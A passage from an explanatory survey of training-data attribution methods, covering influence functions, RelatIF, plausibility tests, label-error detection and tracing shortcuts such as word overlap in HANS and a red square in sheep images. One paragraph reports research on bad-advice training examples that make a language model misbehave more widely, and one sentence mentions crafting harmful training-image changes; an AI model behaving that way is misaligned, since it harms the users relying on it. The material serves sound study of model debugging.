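A second version limits the expected change in the model's losses instead of the movement of its parameters. It divides the influence score by $\sqrt{\text{self-influence}(z)}$, which cancels the length of $u_z$ and ranks examples by the cosine alone. The three-point model has only one parameter, so a gradient can point in only two directions. A and B therefore tie under both versions, and C gets the same score with a minus sign, even though removing B has by far the largest effect.

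With the second version, the CIFAR-10 lists contained 26,550 different images, whose recorded labels had an average probability of 0.92. For "Vasyukov", RelatIF listed Russian names ending in "kov", such as Gasyukov and Haryukov. At most 5.6% of RelatIF's CIFAR-10 choices were among the query's closest images by pixel distance, so the lists were not simply nearest neighbours.

Barshan and colleagues also tested each method's choices by retraining a logistic regression on handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, they removed the training example that each method ranked as most helpful. The table gives the average results.

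| How the example was chosen | Rise in query loss | Movement of parameters | Overall change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| RelatIF, limiting parameters | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| RelatIF, limiting losses | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The examples RelatIF chose had about four fifths as much effect on the query as those chosen by influence functions, and about a tenth as much effect on the rest of the model. The standard errors for the query loss are around 0.0025, so the difference on that measure could be chance. Logistic regression is also the easiest case for influence estimates, and the result may not carry over to deep networks.

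RelatIF makes wrong labels harder to find because it removes what makes those examples stand out. Nematov and colleagues showed this with text messages labeled as spam or not spam. They added 88 French messages labeled as spam and 22 labeled as not spam, so that the model learned to treat French as a sign of spam. When the query was a French message, the 22 exceptions should have appeared among the harmful examples. Exceptions made up 91% of the harmful examples that influence functions listed, but only 25% of those that RelatIF listed. The figures were 74% and 10% for a second planted rule, and 86% and 15% for a third.

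*The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) likewise found that suppressing high-loss examples can make explanations less correct. Barshan and colleagues acknowledge that a data scientist with faulty data may want to see both lists.

### Dogs that help a model recognise a fish

Even an accurate list without outliers can look irrelevant. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. One was the Inception network with only its last layer retrained, and the other was a support vector machine that compared raw pixels. They computed influence scores for a fish picture that both classified correctly.

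The support vector machine behaved much like a nearest-neighbour method. Fish with pixels similar to the query's were mostly helpful, dogs were mostly harmful, and images far from the query had almost no influence. For Inception, both dogs and fish could be helpful or harmful. The two most helpful images showed the distinctive features of clownfish, but some of the most helpful images were dogs that the network represented very differently from the query.

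The formula for logistic regression shows how a dog image can help the model classify a fish. The sign of the score depends on whether the two labels match and on the sign of $x_q^\top H^{-1}x$, which compares the two images' features. The dog and fish have different labels, so the dog helps only if this comparison is negative, which means its features point away from the fish's. When the model learns that those features indicate a dog, it becomes more likely to classify an image with the opposite features as a fish.

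A user who sees the dog in the list cannot know this. The dog could also be there because the score is wrong, which may be why the iguana was in the list for the kit fox. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that, in text, an influential example may share a feature with the query other than the one under study.

### Faithful lists and plausible lists

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces the user. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposed minimum tests for both. The faithfulness test requires the ranking of training examples to differ between a trained network and one with random weights.

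For plausibility, the identical class test requires the top example to have the same label as the prediction, so a picture of a dog fails as the top example for a prediction of "cat". The identical subclass test uses a model trained to distinguish two groups, each made by randomly merging original classes. The top example must come from the same original class as the query. The table gives average pass rates across images, text and tabular data.

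| Score | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| RelatIF | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Cosine of last-layer vectors | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues traced the low scores to a few examples with very large gradients. Influence functions selected these examples regardless of the query's class. They recommend using the cosine similarity between gradients, which ignores gradient length. They argue that users who see illogical explanations will stop trusting even an accurate model, but they did not test this on users.

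The identical class test is a poor guide to faithfulness. A faithful explanation of Koh and Liang's network would fail it whenever a dog really was the most helpful training image for a fish. Yet a method that ranked a random example with the predicted label first and shuffled the rest would pass both this test and the test of faithfulness.

The subclass test could even penalise a method for revealing a shortcut. Suppose a model has learned from pictures of frogs to associate grass with animals, and it classifies a cat as an animal because of the grass behind it. A frog on grass would then be the right explanation, but it would fail the test. Hanawa and colleagues meant their tests only for explanations that present similar examples, and the requirements are reasonable for that purpose. They are unsuitable for choosing a method to find faults, because the correct explanation of a faulty model's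 prediction often looks wrong.

Some systems avoid the conflict by making a weaker claim about the examples they show. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training data that the model represents most similarly to its output, but explicitly does not claim that those data influenced the output.

### Language models as judges

Some researchers ask a language model to judge the retrieved examples. *LoRIF* used Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate the top training example for 1,000 queries to each of two large models, on a scale from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical). The judge saw up to 2,000 characters of each text but not the influence scores. On OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF's examples averaged 3.04, compared with 2.49 for LoGRA, an earlier influence method.

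The same experiment shows that such ratings cannot replace a test of influence. Examples chosen by the similarity of the model's internal vectors averaged 2.83, so the judge found them more relevant than LoGRA's. But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on the retrieved examples, LoGRA's raised the probability of the query's answer almost four times as much as the similarity-based ones did. LoRIF did best on both measures, so examples can be both relevant and influential. *LoRIF* acknowledges that the judge may have systematic preferences and that it rated only the first example in each list.

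A judge can also miss what makes an example influential. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examines training examples of bad advice that can make a language model misbehave more widely. A language model judge rated the advice on qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and potential for harm. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to be more influential, but the correlation was only moderate. Choosing training data by these ratings changed the rate of misbehaviour less than choosing it by influence scores did.

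### Sorting examples by what they do

AIDE sorts the influential examples into four sets, according to whether each one is helpful or harmful and whether its label matches the prediction. One set holds helpful examples whose label differs from the prediction.

| | Same label as the prediction | Different label |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Support | Support by contrast |
| Harmful | Oppose by contrast | Oppose |

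The user sees both helpful sets for a correct prediction, "support" and "oppose" for an ambiguous one, and all four sets for a wrong one. AIDE first discards every example whose score is not extreme. From each set it then picks a small group $E$ that maximises

$$\sum_{z\in E}\big(\alpha\,|I(z,q)| + \beta\,P(z,q)\big) + \gamma\,D(E)$$

Here $I$ is the influence score, $P$ is the example's similarity to the query, and $D$ is higher when the chosen examples differ from one another. Nematov and colleagues chose weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. An example must be influential to qualify, but similarity strongly affects which qualifying examples the user sees. This keeps outliers that resemble the query. In the French test, 90% of the examples in AIDE's "oppose" set were exceptions, about the same as for influence functions.

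Comparing the four sets can help a user spot a shortcut. When a model misclassified a fish as a dog, the "support" and "oppose" examples all contained people, but people were not a distinguishing feature of the "support by contrast" examples. Nematov and colleagues concluded that the model associated people with dogs, and they found people in other fish pictures that it had misclassified. They did not retrain the model to confirm this, and they note that the ordinary influence list also gave some evidence of the role of people.

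AIDE's user study had 33 unpaid volunteers, ranging from master's students to professors. After being told how AIDE works, they saw three explanations, one each for a correct, a wrong and an ambiguous prediction. On a five-point scale, 31 of the 33 agreed that the explanation of the correct prediction helped them understand it. For the wrong prediction 26 agreed, and for the ambiguous one 24. Of the 32 who answered a further question about the wrong prediction, 28 said the explanation helped them understand how to improve the model.

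The study measured only the volunteers' opinions. They did not have to find a wrong label or identify a shortcut, and nobody checked whether they had understood the model correctly. Nematov and colleagues included no comparison with another method because they worried that participants would guess which answers the researchers wanted, and they had too few people for a separate control group. The volunteers rated the explanation of the correct prediction most favourably, where there was no error to explain.

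## Ranking training data to find wrong labels

To clean a dataset rather than explain one prediction, a researcher can score every training example and check the labels from the top of the ranking down. Finding wrong labels this way is one of the most common practical tests of attribution methods, because researchers can plant the errors and then know which examples a good ranking should find.

### How the test works

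Researchers change some of the training labels, usually 10% or 20%, and train a model on the altered data. They then rank the training examples by score and count how many of the changed labels appear in the first part of the list. If 10% of the labels are wrong, checking a random fifth of the data finds about a fifth of them, while a perfect ranking puts them all in the first tenth. A program does the checking instead of a person, and it corrects every changed label it reaches without altering any correct ones.

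The usual score is self-influence, the estimated effect of an example on its own loss. The alternative score measures how much an example harms other predictions, either on a clean validation set or on test examples that the model gets wrong. Unlike self-influence, it requires extra data with correct labels. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) tests both kinds of score. Myrtakis (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, warns that when a score adds up effects on many predictions, positive and negative effects can cancel out and leave a misleading score of zero.

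Many papers report the result as an AUC, the chance that a random wrong label ranks above a random correct one. An AUC that sounds high can still mean a lot of wasted checking. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and the scores for wrong and correct labels follow normal distributions with the same spread. With an AUC of 0.80, about 38% of the labels in the first tenth of the list would be wrong. With an AUC of 0.54, about 13% would be, barely better than the 10% expected from checking at random.

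### Spam, digits and photographs

Koh and Liang ran the test on 4,147 training emails, using a logistic regression on the words in each email. They flipped a random 10% of the spam labels and repeated the experiment 40 times with different flips. Checking emails in order of self-influence found the flipped labels sooner than checking them in order of loss or at random.

For logistic regression, self-influence is the product of two factors:

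$$\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)^2 \;\cdot\; x^\top H^{-1}x$$

The first factor rises with the loss, so the ranking differs from a ranking by loss only because of the second factor, which is large for emails with unusual words. The second factor probably helps because the model can fit a wrong label on such an email by adjusting the weights of those words, which hardly affects other emails. The email's loss is then low, but the large second factor partly offsets this.

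The second factor can also make the ranking worse. In the three-point model from the earlier sections, self-influence equals the loss times $x^2$. The mislabeled point C has more than six times the loss of the correctly labeled point B, but only 1.6 times its self-influence.

Garima and colleagues made their wrong labels more realistic by first training a model on the correct labels, then giving 10% of the training examples the incorrect label that this model scored highest. On CIFAR-10, the first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and representer points. All three methods used only the last layer. TracIn also did best on handwritten digits, where it and influence functions used all the parameters.

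Much of TracIn's lead on CIFAR-10 may come from measuring gradients earlier in training. By the end of training, even the mislabeled examples had tiny gradients. TracIn used checkpoints from throughout training, starting with the 30th pass through the data, while influence functions used only the final model. Averaging the loss over the same checkpoints might have worked nearly as well, but Garima and colleagues compared only the three attribution methods.

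The best method varies between experiments. Panda and colleagues mislabeled 20% of MNIST and found that f-INE and TracIn were almost equal, with influence functions 3.83% behind on average and TRAK 13.85% behind. Deng and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and TRAK was the only method that beat chance. For text, *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) flipped 20% of the labels in five datasets and fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on them. Methods that compress the gradients generally outperformed those that use other approximations.

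Li, Le and colleagues (2025) report results for larger networks in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*. They trained a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes images, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For the detection test, they gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. They compared ordinary scores with scores that give each group of parameters, such as a layer, its own weight. They chose the weights to make the highest scores stand out from the rest, which doesn't require knowing which labels are wrong. The table also shows each method's linear datamodeling score (LDS).

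| Network | Method | LDS | AUC for wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TracIn | 0.114 | 0.544 |
| ResNet-18 | TracIn, weighted | 0.239 | 0.615 |
| ResNet-18 | TRAK | 0.169 | 0.597 |
| ResNet-18 | TRAK, weighted | 0.233 | 0.677 |
| ViT-B/16 | TracIn | 0.097 | 0.713 |
| ViT-B/16 | TracIn, weighted | 0.176 | 0.836 |
| ViT-B/16 | TRAK | 0.148 | 0.801 |
| ViT-B/16 | TRAK, weighted | 0.167 | 0.835 |

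Weighting improved both the predictions of retraining effects and the AUC for finding wrong labels in every case. However, each method predicted retraining effects better for the ResNet and found wrong labels better with the ViT. A developer therefore can't infer from a good AUC that the scores predict the effects of retraining.

### From digits to chest X-rays

In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) ranked training images by their average effect on the test images that the model misclassified. To study labeling errors that mainly affect one group, they took about 11,800 images of handwritten 4s and 9s and relabeled 20% of the 9s as 4s, leaving the labels of the 4s unchanged. Almost 90% of the relabeled images scored above a threshold that only 0.40% of the other images exceeded. About 1,070 wrong labels and 40 correct ones were above the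 threshold, so a reviewer would spend little time checking correct labels.

The conditions favoured the method. Jørgensen and colleagues tried several networks and chose the one in which flipped labels had the clearest effect. They also knew which labels they had flipped, so they could see which threshold worked well, while a developer with a real dataset would have to guess it.

They then used CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, and relabeled 20% of the scans showing pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) as negative. The flipped scans again tended to have higher scores, but many correctly labeled scans also had high scores. For one misclassified scan, 3 of the 10 most harmful training scans had flipped labels, and some of the 10 had odd patterns or artifacts.

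Jørgensen and colleagues flipped 20% of the positive labels and describe the two classes as fairly balanced, so perhaps 10% of all labels were wrong. At that rate, ten scans chosen at random would include three or more flipped ones about 7% of the time. They consider their 3 out of 10 better than chance by comparing it with 20%, so the result is more impressive than they suggest, although it comes from only one list.

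The X-ray network had 11 million parameters, so the researchers calculated the Hessian for its last layer only. They suggest that this approximation and the limited training data may explain the weaker result. The experiment cannot separate these causes because the images, the network and the Hessian approximation all changed at once.

### Why inaccurate scores can still find wrong labels

On MNIST, Deng and colleagues found that most methods ranked flipped labels better than chance, for both a logistic regression and a small neural network, and that some were nearly perfect. But none of the methods predicted the leave-one-out effect well for the neural network.

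This is possible because self-influence grows with the square of the gradient, and a wrong label usually produces a large gradient. In logistic regression, an example whose recorded label the model gives a probability of 1% has a gradient 99 times as large as one with similar inputs whose label gets 99%. The square of that ratio is almost 10,000, so a sixfold error like the one for point B would not change the order of two such examples.

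Self-influence also avoids the hardest part of explaining a prediction, working out which training examples affected a different input. It compares each example's gradient with itself, so it cannot match an example to the wrong query or get the direction of the effect wrong. A method that scores training examples by the length of their gradients and ignores the query could do very well at finding wrong labels, but it would give the same list for every prediction.

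A score that does well on other tests can still fail to find wrong labels. The cosine of two gradients did best on the plausibility tests in the previous section, but Deng and colleagues point out that it cannot beat random guessing here, because it gives every example the same self-score. Even an accurate score can rank a wrong label too low, as in the three-point model, where exact retraining puts B above C.

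Good results on this test are therefore evidence that a ranking can save a reviewer time, but only weak evidence that the method's top ten examples explain a given prediction. Ranking by harm to misclassified queries is a somewhat stronger test because the method has to get the direction of each effect right, though a large gradient still makes an example more likely to rank near the top.

### Scores from untrained models

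Zhang and colleagues tested whether an untrained model is enough to find wrong labels. They flipped 10% of the labels in sets of 1,000 examples and computed the scores using models with random parameters. They used a logistic regression and a three-layer network for MNIST, and a ResNet-9 for pictures of cats and dogs. TRAK, influence functions and TracIn all had AUCs above 0.5, while representer points were close to chance. TRAK did best, and averaging over more random models improved its results.

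TRAK's result probably arises because its curvature matrix already contains information about the labels. TRAK builds the matrix from all the training examples' gradients, which normally depend on the recorded labels. If almost every round digit has the label 0, a round digit labeled 7 has a gradient in a direction that few others share. The curvature correction enlarges such gradients, even if the network has learned nothing. This does not explain the result for TracIn, which has no such matrix. In the three-point model, TracIn's self-scores at the starting slope do not distinguish the mislabeled C from the correct A.

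An untrained model has not learned from any example, so its attribution scores cannot describe the effects of training. Beating chance at finding flipped labels therefore does not show that an attribution method explains a trained model. Retraining tests have the same problem to a lesser degree, because attribution scores from untrained models also had linear datamodeling scores above zero. Researchers could make both tests stricter by reporting how much a method improves when it uses the trained model instead of an untrained one.

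### Loss, confident learning and ALED

Of the alternatives, ranking by loss takes the least compute, since it needs only the model's prediction for each training example. Koh and Liang's results on emails are evidence that self-influence can do better. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that self-influence has a better theoretical basis than loss for finding wrong labels. They tested it on four image datasets with 10% wrong labels, but did not compare it with loss.

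Confident learning, the method behind Northcutt and colleagues' counts of label errors, also uses only the model's predictions. It sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class on examples labeled with it. If the model gives a picture labeled "cat" a probability of "dog" above the dog threshold, the method treats the picture as a likely dog. Separate thresholds help because models are often more confident about some classes than others, which would distort a simple ranking by loss.

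*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) presents ALED, which uses the network's internal features instead. A network may memorise a wrong label in its final layer while its earlier layers still represent the image much like others of its true class. ALED takes the features just before the final layer, reduces them to a few dimensions and fits a normal distribution to each class, using an estimator that outliers barely affect. It flags an image if its features are more than twice as likely under the other class's distribution as under the recorded class's.

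Chaudhry and colleagues compared ALED with confident learning on four sets of medical images with 5% of the labels flipped at random. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, with a pre-trained network, ALED found 84.7% of the wrong labels and confident learning found 42.3%. In a set of 1,000 images with 50 wrong labels, ALED would find about 42 of them and also flag 9 correct labels, while confident learning would find 21 and flag 2 correct labels.

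In a separate test with 10% of the labels flipped, removing the images each method flagged and retraining the network reduced test errors by 33.8% with ALED, 6.2% with confident learning, and 13.5% with a version of confident learning that uses the network's features.

ALED's advantage comes largely from where it sets the cut-off. The two methods often had similar areas under the precision-recall curve, a measure of the quality of the whole ranking, so a reviewer working down the list until errors become rare might notice little difference. The advantage shrank when the networks started from random parameters, and all the methods did badly on a set of only 546 training images. ALED handles just two classes at a time, so a problem with more classes has to be split up.

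Chaudhry and colleagues did not test any influence method, so it is unclear whether self-influence would beat ALED or confident learning on the same images. ALED and confident learning are a sensible first choice for someone who only needs a list of suspect labels, because they don't require gradients for individual examples or an inverse Hessian. Influence scores are more useful when it matters which predictions an error affects. For instance, they can rank labels by how much they harm predictions for a particular group of patients, which the loss alone cannot do.

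### Errors that follow a rule

*Integrated Influence* (2025) explains why randomly flipped labels stand out. The flipped examples have no common pattern, so each one contradicts both the correct examples and the other flipped ones. The model can fit such a label only by memorising that example.

When annotators repeat a mistake, each wrong label makes the model more likely to predict the others. Suppose a training set contains tiger photographs that the model cannot tell apart, and annotators have labeled some of them "cheetah". A model that fits the data well predicts "cheetah" for these photographs with a probability equal to the share of wrong labels. The inputs are effectively the same, so self-influence depends only on the squared gradient.

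| Share labeled "cheetah" | Relative self-influence of a wrong label | Relative self-influence of a correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

When 10% of the labels are wrong, they are easy to find. At 50%, the score cannot separate them from the correct ones, and at 80% it ranks the few correct labels as the most suspicious. Ranking by loss has the same problem. An inspector who reached those correct labels might change them to match the wrong majority.

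The benchmarks differ greatly from this situation. Garima and colleagues used plausible confusions as wrong labels, but mislabeled only 10% of the examples. Jørgensen and colleagues changed labels in one direction, but left 80% of the 9s correctly labeled.

Ranking by harm to queries could still work when most labels in a group are wrong, if the queries are labeled correctly. If a query shows a tiger with the label "tiger", each training tiger labeled "cheetah" raises the query's loss and each one labeled "tiger" lowers it, however many of each there are. All the wrong labels therefore count as harmful. This is an advantage over loss and self-influence, because the queries supply information that the training labels lack, but someone has to label those queries correctly first.

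Ye and colleagues used a clean validation set this way in the CIFAR-10 test described earlier. The human labeling errors in that test are more realistic than random flips, but the overall AUC does not show how well the method did on groups where most labels were wrong.

### Unusual examples with correct labels

Correct but unusual examples can also have high self-influence, as the three-point model illustrated. Zhu and Cangelosi calculated self-influence for the original MNIST images, without changing any labels, and inspected the top 20. They judged 16 to be mislabeled or ambiguous, including 3s that looked like 8s and a barely legible 2. The list is useful to a reviewer, but the share of wrong labels could be lower than 16 out of 20, because an ambiguous digit may well have the label its writer intended. Zhu and Cangelosi also knew that the images came from the top of the ranking, which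 may have made them more likely to see faults.

High self-influence is not a reliable sign of an unusual example. Myrtakis compared several influence-based scores on image and tabular data and found that self-influence detected mislabeled examples well, but none of the scores could detect anomalous ones. An odd input may have a small gradient if the model predicts its label confidently.

False alarms matter more when wrong labels are rare. In Jørgensen and colleagues' digit experiment, about 10% of the labels were wrong, and about 96% of the images above the threshold had wrong labels. If the threshold separated wrong labels from correct ones equally well but only 1% of the labels were wrong, that 96% would fall to about 69%.

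Automatically deleting every example above a threshold would also remove unusual but correct examples, which a person checking the list could keep. In Koh and Liang's hospital data, three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, so the fourth child's record would probably have high self-influence. Deleting it would remove the only training record typical of the children in the original data.

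## Tracing a shortcut back to the training examples that taught it

A user can find wrong labels by checking ranked examples one at a time, but to find a shortcut, they have to guess what the examples have in common and then test the guess. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure for this. The user chooses a set of queries, computes explanations for them, looks for features that appear unusually often, and changes those features in the queries to see whether the predictions change.

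To check whether a model uses chest drains as a shortcut for detecting collapsed lungs, a developer could pick an X-ray that the model classifies as a collapsed lung and look at the ten training X-rays with the highest influence scores. If eight of them show a drain, that is weak evidence when 80% of all the collapsed lung X-rays in the training set show one. The developer would need to compare them with other X-rays, such as ten random ones with the same label. Even if drains are clearly more common in the high-scoring X-rays, the cause could be something that accompanies drains, such as a particular X-ray machine. Editing the drain out of the original X-ray and running the model again is a more direct test.

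The choice of query matters because an influence score measures an example's effect on one prediction. Suppose a model's only input is whether an X-ray shows a drain. It would learn one rate of collapsed lungs for X-rays with drains and another for those without. Removing a training X-ray with a drain would change only the first rate, so that X-ray's score would be zero for every query without a drain. Real networks don't separate cases this cleanly, but a developer still usually needs a query that triggers the shortcut.

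A developer who does not know the shortcut cannot choose such queries on purpose. Misclassified inputs are a natural place to start, though many errors have other causes. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest challenge for this approach is building a useful set of queries.

### Word overlap in language inference

In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. Models often answer yes just because the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set, to expose this shortcut. Every word of a HANS hypothesis also appears in its premise, but only half of the pairs are entailments.

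In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) tested whether influence scores can reveal this shortcut. They trained the language model BERT on 10,000 pairs from MNLI, a general inference dataset, and explained its predictions for 30 HANS queries.

They first checked the scores by retraining. For each query, they removed the 10% of training pairs that most supported the prediction, and the model's confidence fell by 11.6% on average over five random starts. Removing a random 10% changed it by only 0.1%. The high-scoring pairs therefore mattered to the prediction as a group, although this test could not show whether they were ranked correctly within the group.

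For the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager", the model correctly predicted entailment. None of the most supportive training pairs that Han and colleagues list had anything to do with managers or secretaries. One used "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis, and another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". The strongest opposing pairs also had many words in common between premise and hypothesis, but they were labeled non-entailment. The examples are linked by this overlap within each pair rather than by a common topic or vocabulary, so someone who had never heard of the overlap shortcut could easily dismiss the list as noise.

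To measure the pattern, Han and colleagues calculated the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise for each training pair. They then fitted a curve to this overlap as a function of the pair's influence score $s$, measured in standard deviations from the mean:

$$\text{overlap} \approx a\,s^2 + b\,s + c$$

A positive $a$ means that overlap is higher among both the most supportive and the most opposing pairs. For the HANS queries, $a$ averaged about 0.0033. Ignoring the linear term, a pair whose score is ten standard deviations from the mean would have an overlap about 33 percentage points higher than a pair with an average score. For 50 ordinary MNLI queries, $a$ averaged 0.00065, and the same difference would be only 6.5 points. Both sets of queries used the same model and training data, so a developer who looked only at ordinary queries would have seen a much weaker sign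 of the shortcut.

Han and colleagues also changed the queries by negating the hypothesis in each HANS pair that was an entailment. For instance, "the lawyers saw the professor" became "the lawyers did not see the professor". The value of $a$ for word overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053. They fitted a similar curve for negation words, and its $a$ rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. The influential examples therefore changed with the cue in the query, as one would expect if the model used both cues.

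But the pattern does not show how much a cue affected the answer. The value of $a$ was almost the same for HANS queries that the model classified as entailments and for those it classified as non-entailments, where it had evidently not followed the overlap rule. HANS queries also all have complete overlap, so training pairs with high overlap resemble them and could score higher for that reason alone. Han and colleagues therefore describe finding an artifact in the top examples as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model exploited it.

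They also knew from earlier research that word overlap was a shortcut, so they knew to calculate it for every training pair. Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that the experiment did not test whether anyone could have discovered the shortcut from the examples. Already suspecting a shortcut also seems to matter for the people who read such lists.

### Highlighting what made an example influential

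Training-feature attribution makes the common feature easier to spot by marking the parts of a training example that contributed most to its score. An ordinary saliency map can use the gradient of the model's output with respect to the query's features. Training-feature attribution can instead use the gradient of the influence score $I$ with respect to the features $x$ of the training example:

$$\nabla_x\, I\big(q,\,(x, y)\big)$$

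Changing a word with a large gradient would change the score most. Koh and Liang used the same gradient in 2017 to design small, harmful changes to training images. Pezeshkpour and colleagues later used it to find shortcuts in text, and introduced several variants that combine other ways of scoring examples and words.

A program can look for single-word shortcuts without anyone reading the highlighted examples. For each query, it takes the top and bottom 10% of the training examples, picks the most important word in each, and lists the words that come up most often. A person still has to look at the highlighted text to find abstract patterns such as word overlap.

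Pezeshkpour and colleagues first tried the method on IMDB film reviews, some of which contain a numerical rating. They trained BERT to classify reviews as positive or negative, using 5,000 reviews for training and 100 reviews with ratings as queries. Reversing the ratings, for example from 1 to 9, flipped 34% of the predictions, and deleting them flipped 9%, so the model used the ratings. The table shows how often each method put a number from 1 to 10 among its top five words.

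| Method | Reviews where a rating reached the top five |
|---|---|
| Similar training examples, with a classifier to pick words | 99% |
| Relative influence and gradients | 98% |
| Relative influence and integrated gradients | 78% |
| Integrated gradients on the query alone | 78% |
| Gradients on the query alone | 64% |
| Relative influence alone | 0% |

Relative influence is the RelatIF score described earlier, and integrated gradients is a saliency method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The 0% for relative influence alone is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because the method scores only whole examples and the test required a list of words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues made the list by giving every word in an example the same importance, which presumably filled it with common words. A person reading the same reviews might have noticed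 the ratings.

The method with the highest rate retrieved training examples by similarity, without influence scores, and trained a simple classifier to find the words that distinguished the most similar examples from the least similar. Similarity also worked better for word overlap. On 1,000 HANS queries, Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked whether the top highlighted word in a training pair appeared in both its premise and hypothesis. It did 72% to 81% of the time when they retrieved pairs by similarity, just under 40% with relative influence, and 17% for a random word. Highlighted words can therefore suggest a shortcut even when the retrieved examples had little effect on the prediction, but in that case only a test on the model can show that it uses the shortcut.

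Unlike Han and colleagues, Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for shortcuts that nobody had reported. They trained a model on 5,000 tweets that people had labeled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. They found no obvious pattern when they read the training tweets that influenced the model's misclassifications. They did find one in the highlighted words from those tweets, after excluding words on a list of hate-speech terms. The most frequent were "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Saliency on the misclassified tweets alone also ranked "you" and "@" near the top.

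To check the candidates, they replaced each one with a blank in the tweets that contained it. This changed the prediction for 33.3% of the tweets with "white", 13.6% with "you", 12.5% with "is", 10.5% with "@", 7.6% with "!" and 5.0% with "trash". Blanking out a random word changed the prediction for only 1.8%. The model evidently used all six candidates, but they are not necessarily all shortcuts. "White trash" is an insult, so those two words can be relevant to the task. There is a stronger case that "@" and "!" are shortcuts.

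Pezeshkpour and colleagues made a second discovery in BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. The most influential training examples for misclassified questions tended to have the same sentence structure as those questions. For a question about whether veterinary science is the same as veterinary medicine, an influential example was a question about whether a type of basil is the same as sweet basil. The researchers then reworded the test questions. The model reversed only 23% of its answers when "Is X the same as Y?" became "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse all of them. It also reversed 10% when the wording became "Is X and Y the same?", which should reverse none.

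This is good evidence that the model handled these questions badly, but it does not show that it had learned a shortcut. A model that largely ignored the question and relied on the passage would also fail to reverse its answers. Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that the sentence structure was not associated with either answer in the training data, so it does not fit their definition of an artifact.

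In both cases the researchers, who specialize in such models, interpreted the lists themselves. However, results from a study with nine graduate students also favoured highlighting over unmarked examples.

### A shortcut that is missing from the query

Saliency on the query found many of the film ratings because the ratings were in the queries, but it cannot mark a feature that the query lacks. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, created such a case by adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the sheep pictures in a training set of sheep and cows, while leaving the test pictures unchanged. The network learned to recognise sheep by the square, so it often misclassified the test sheep, which had no square, as cows.

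For one of these sheep, a standard saliency map mostly highlighted the animal, so it didn't reveal the problem. The most influential training images were sheep with the red square. Bacha and George then calculated which pixels contributed most to those images' influence scores, and the square stood out.

The highlighted pixels are stronger evidence here than the list of images. Bacha and George ranked training images by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the query's gradient, because influence functions had returned too many outliers. Hanawa and colleagues found that this score almost always ranks an example of the query's class first. If all the training images of sheep contained the square, any method that returned sheep would also have returned squares, whether or not the network used them.

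Bacha and George tested the pixel maps separately on CIFAR-10. They kept only the highest-scoring 20% of the pixels in an influential training image, replaced the rest with an average value, and trained the network for one step on the resulting image. Over 1,000 pairs of test and training images, the loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% of the pixels instead, it rose by 0.083. The maps therefore contain information about how a training image affects the loss on a test image, at least over a single step. When they kept 70% of the pixels, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

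The sheep experiment shows that a query can lead to the training examples behind a shortcut even if it does not contain the shortcut. The model's prediction only has to depend on the shortcut, and a missing feature can change a prediction as much as one that is present. The drain model could not illustrate this because drains were its only feature. The sheep images also contained wool and faces, but training did little to make the network use them because the square was enough. By the same reasoning, an X-ray of a collapsed lung that a model misses because there is no drain could lead a developer to the training X-rays with drains.

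However, such errors may appear only when almost every example in the class contains the shortcut. In another experiment, Bacha and George put a colored patch on between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs, in a dataset that also contained ships and cars. The network still recognised dogs without the patch until nearly all the training dogs had it. Testing ships with the patch revealed the shortcut much sooner, because the network began to misclassify them as dogs when far fewer training dogs had the patch. As the patch became more common, a larger share of the training pixels highlighted most strongly for these ships also fell inside it.

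Adding the feature to an image of another class is therefore a more sensitive test than waiting for errors on images that lack it. But only a developer who already suspects the patch would think to add it to an image of a ship.

### Recovering a property from a known source

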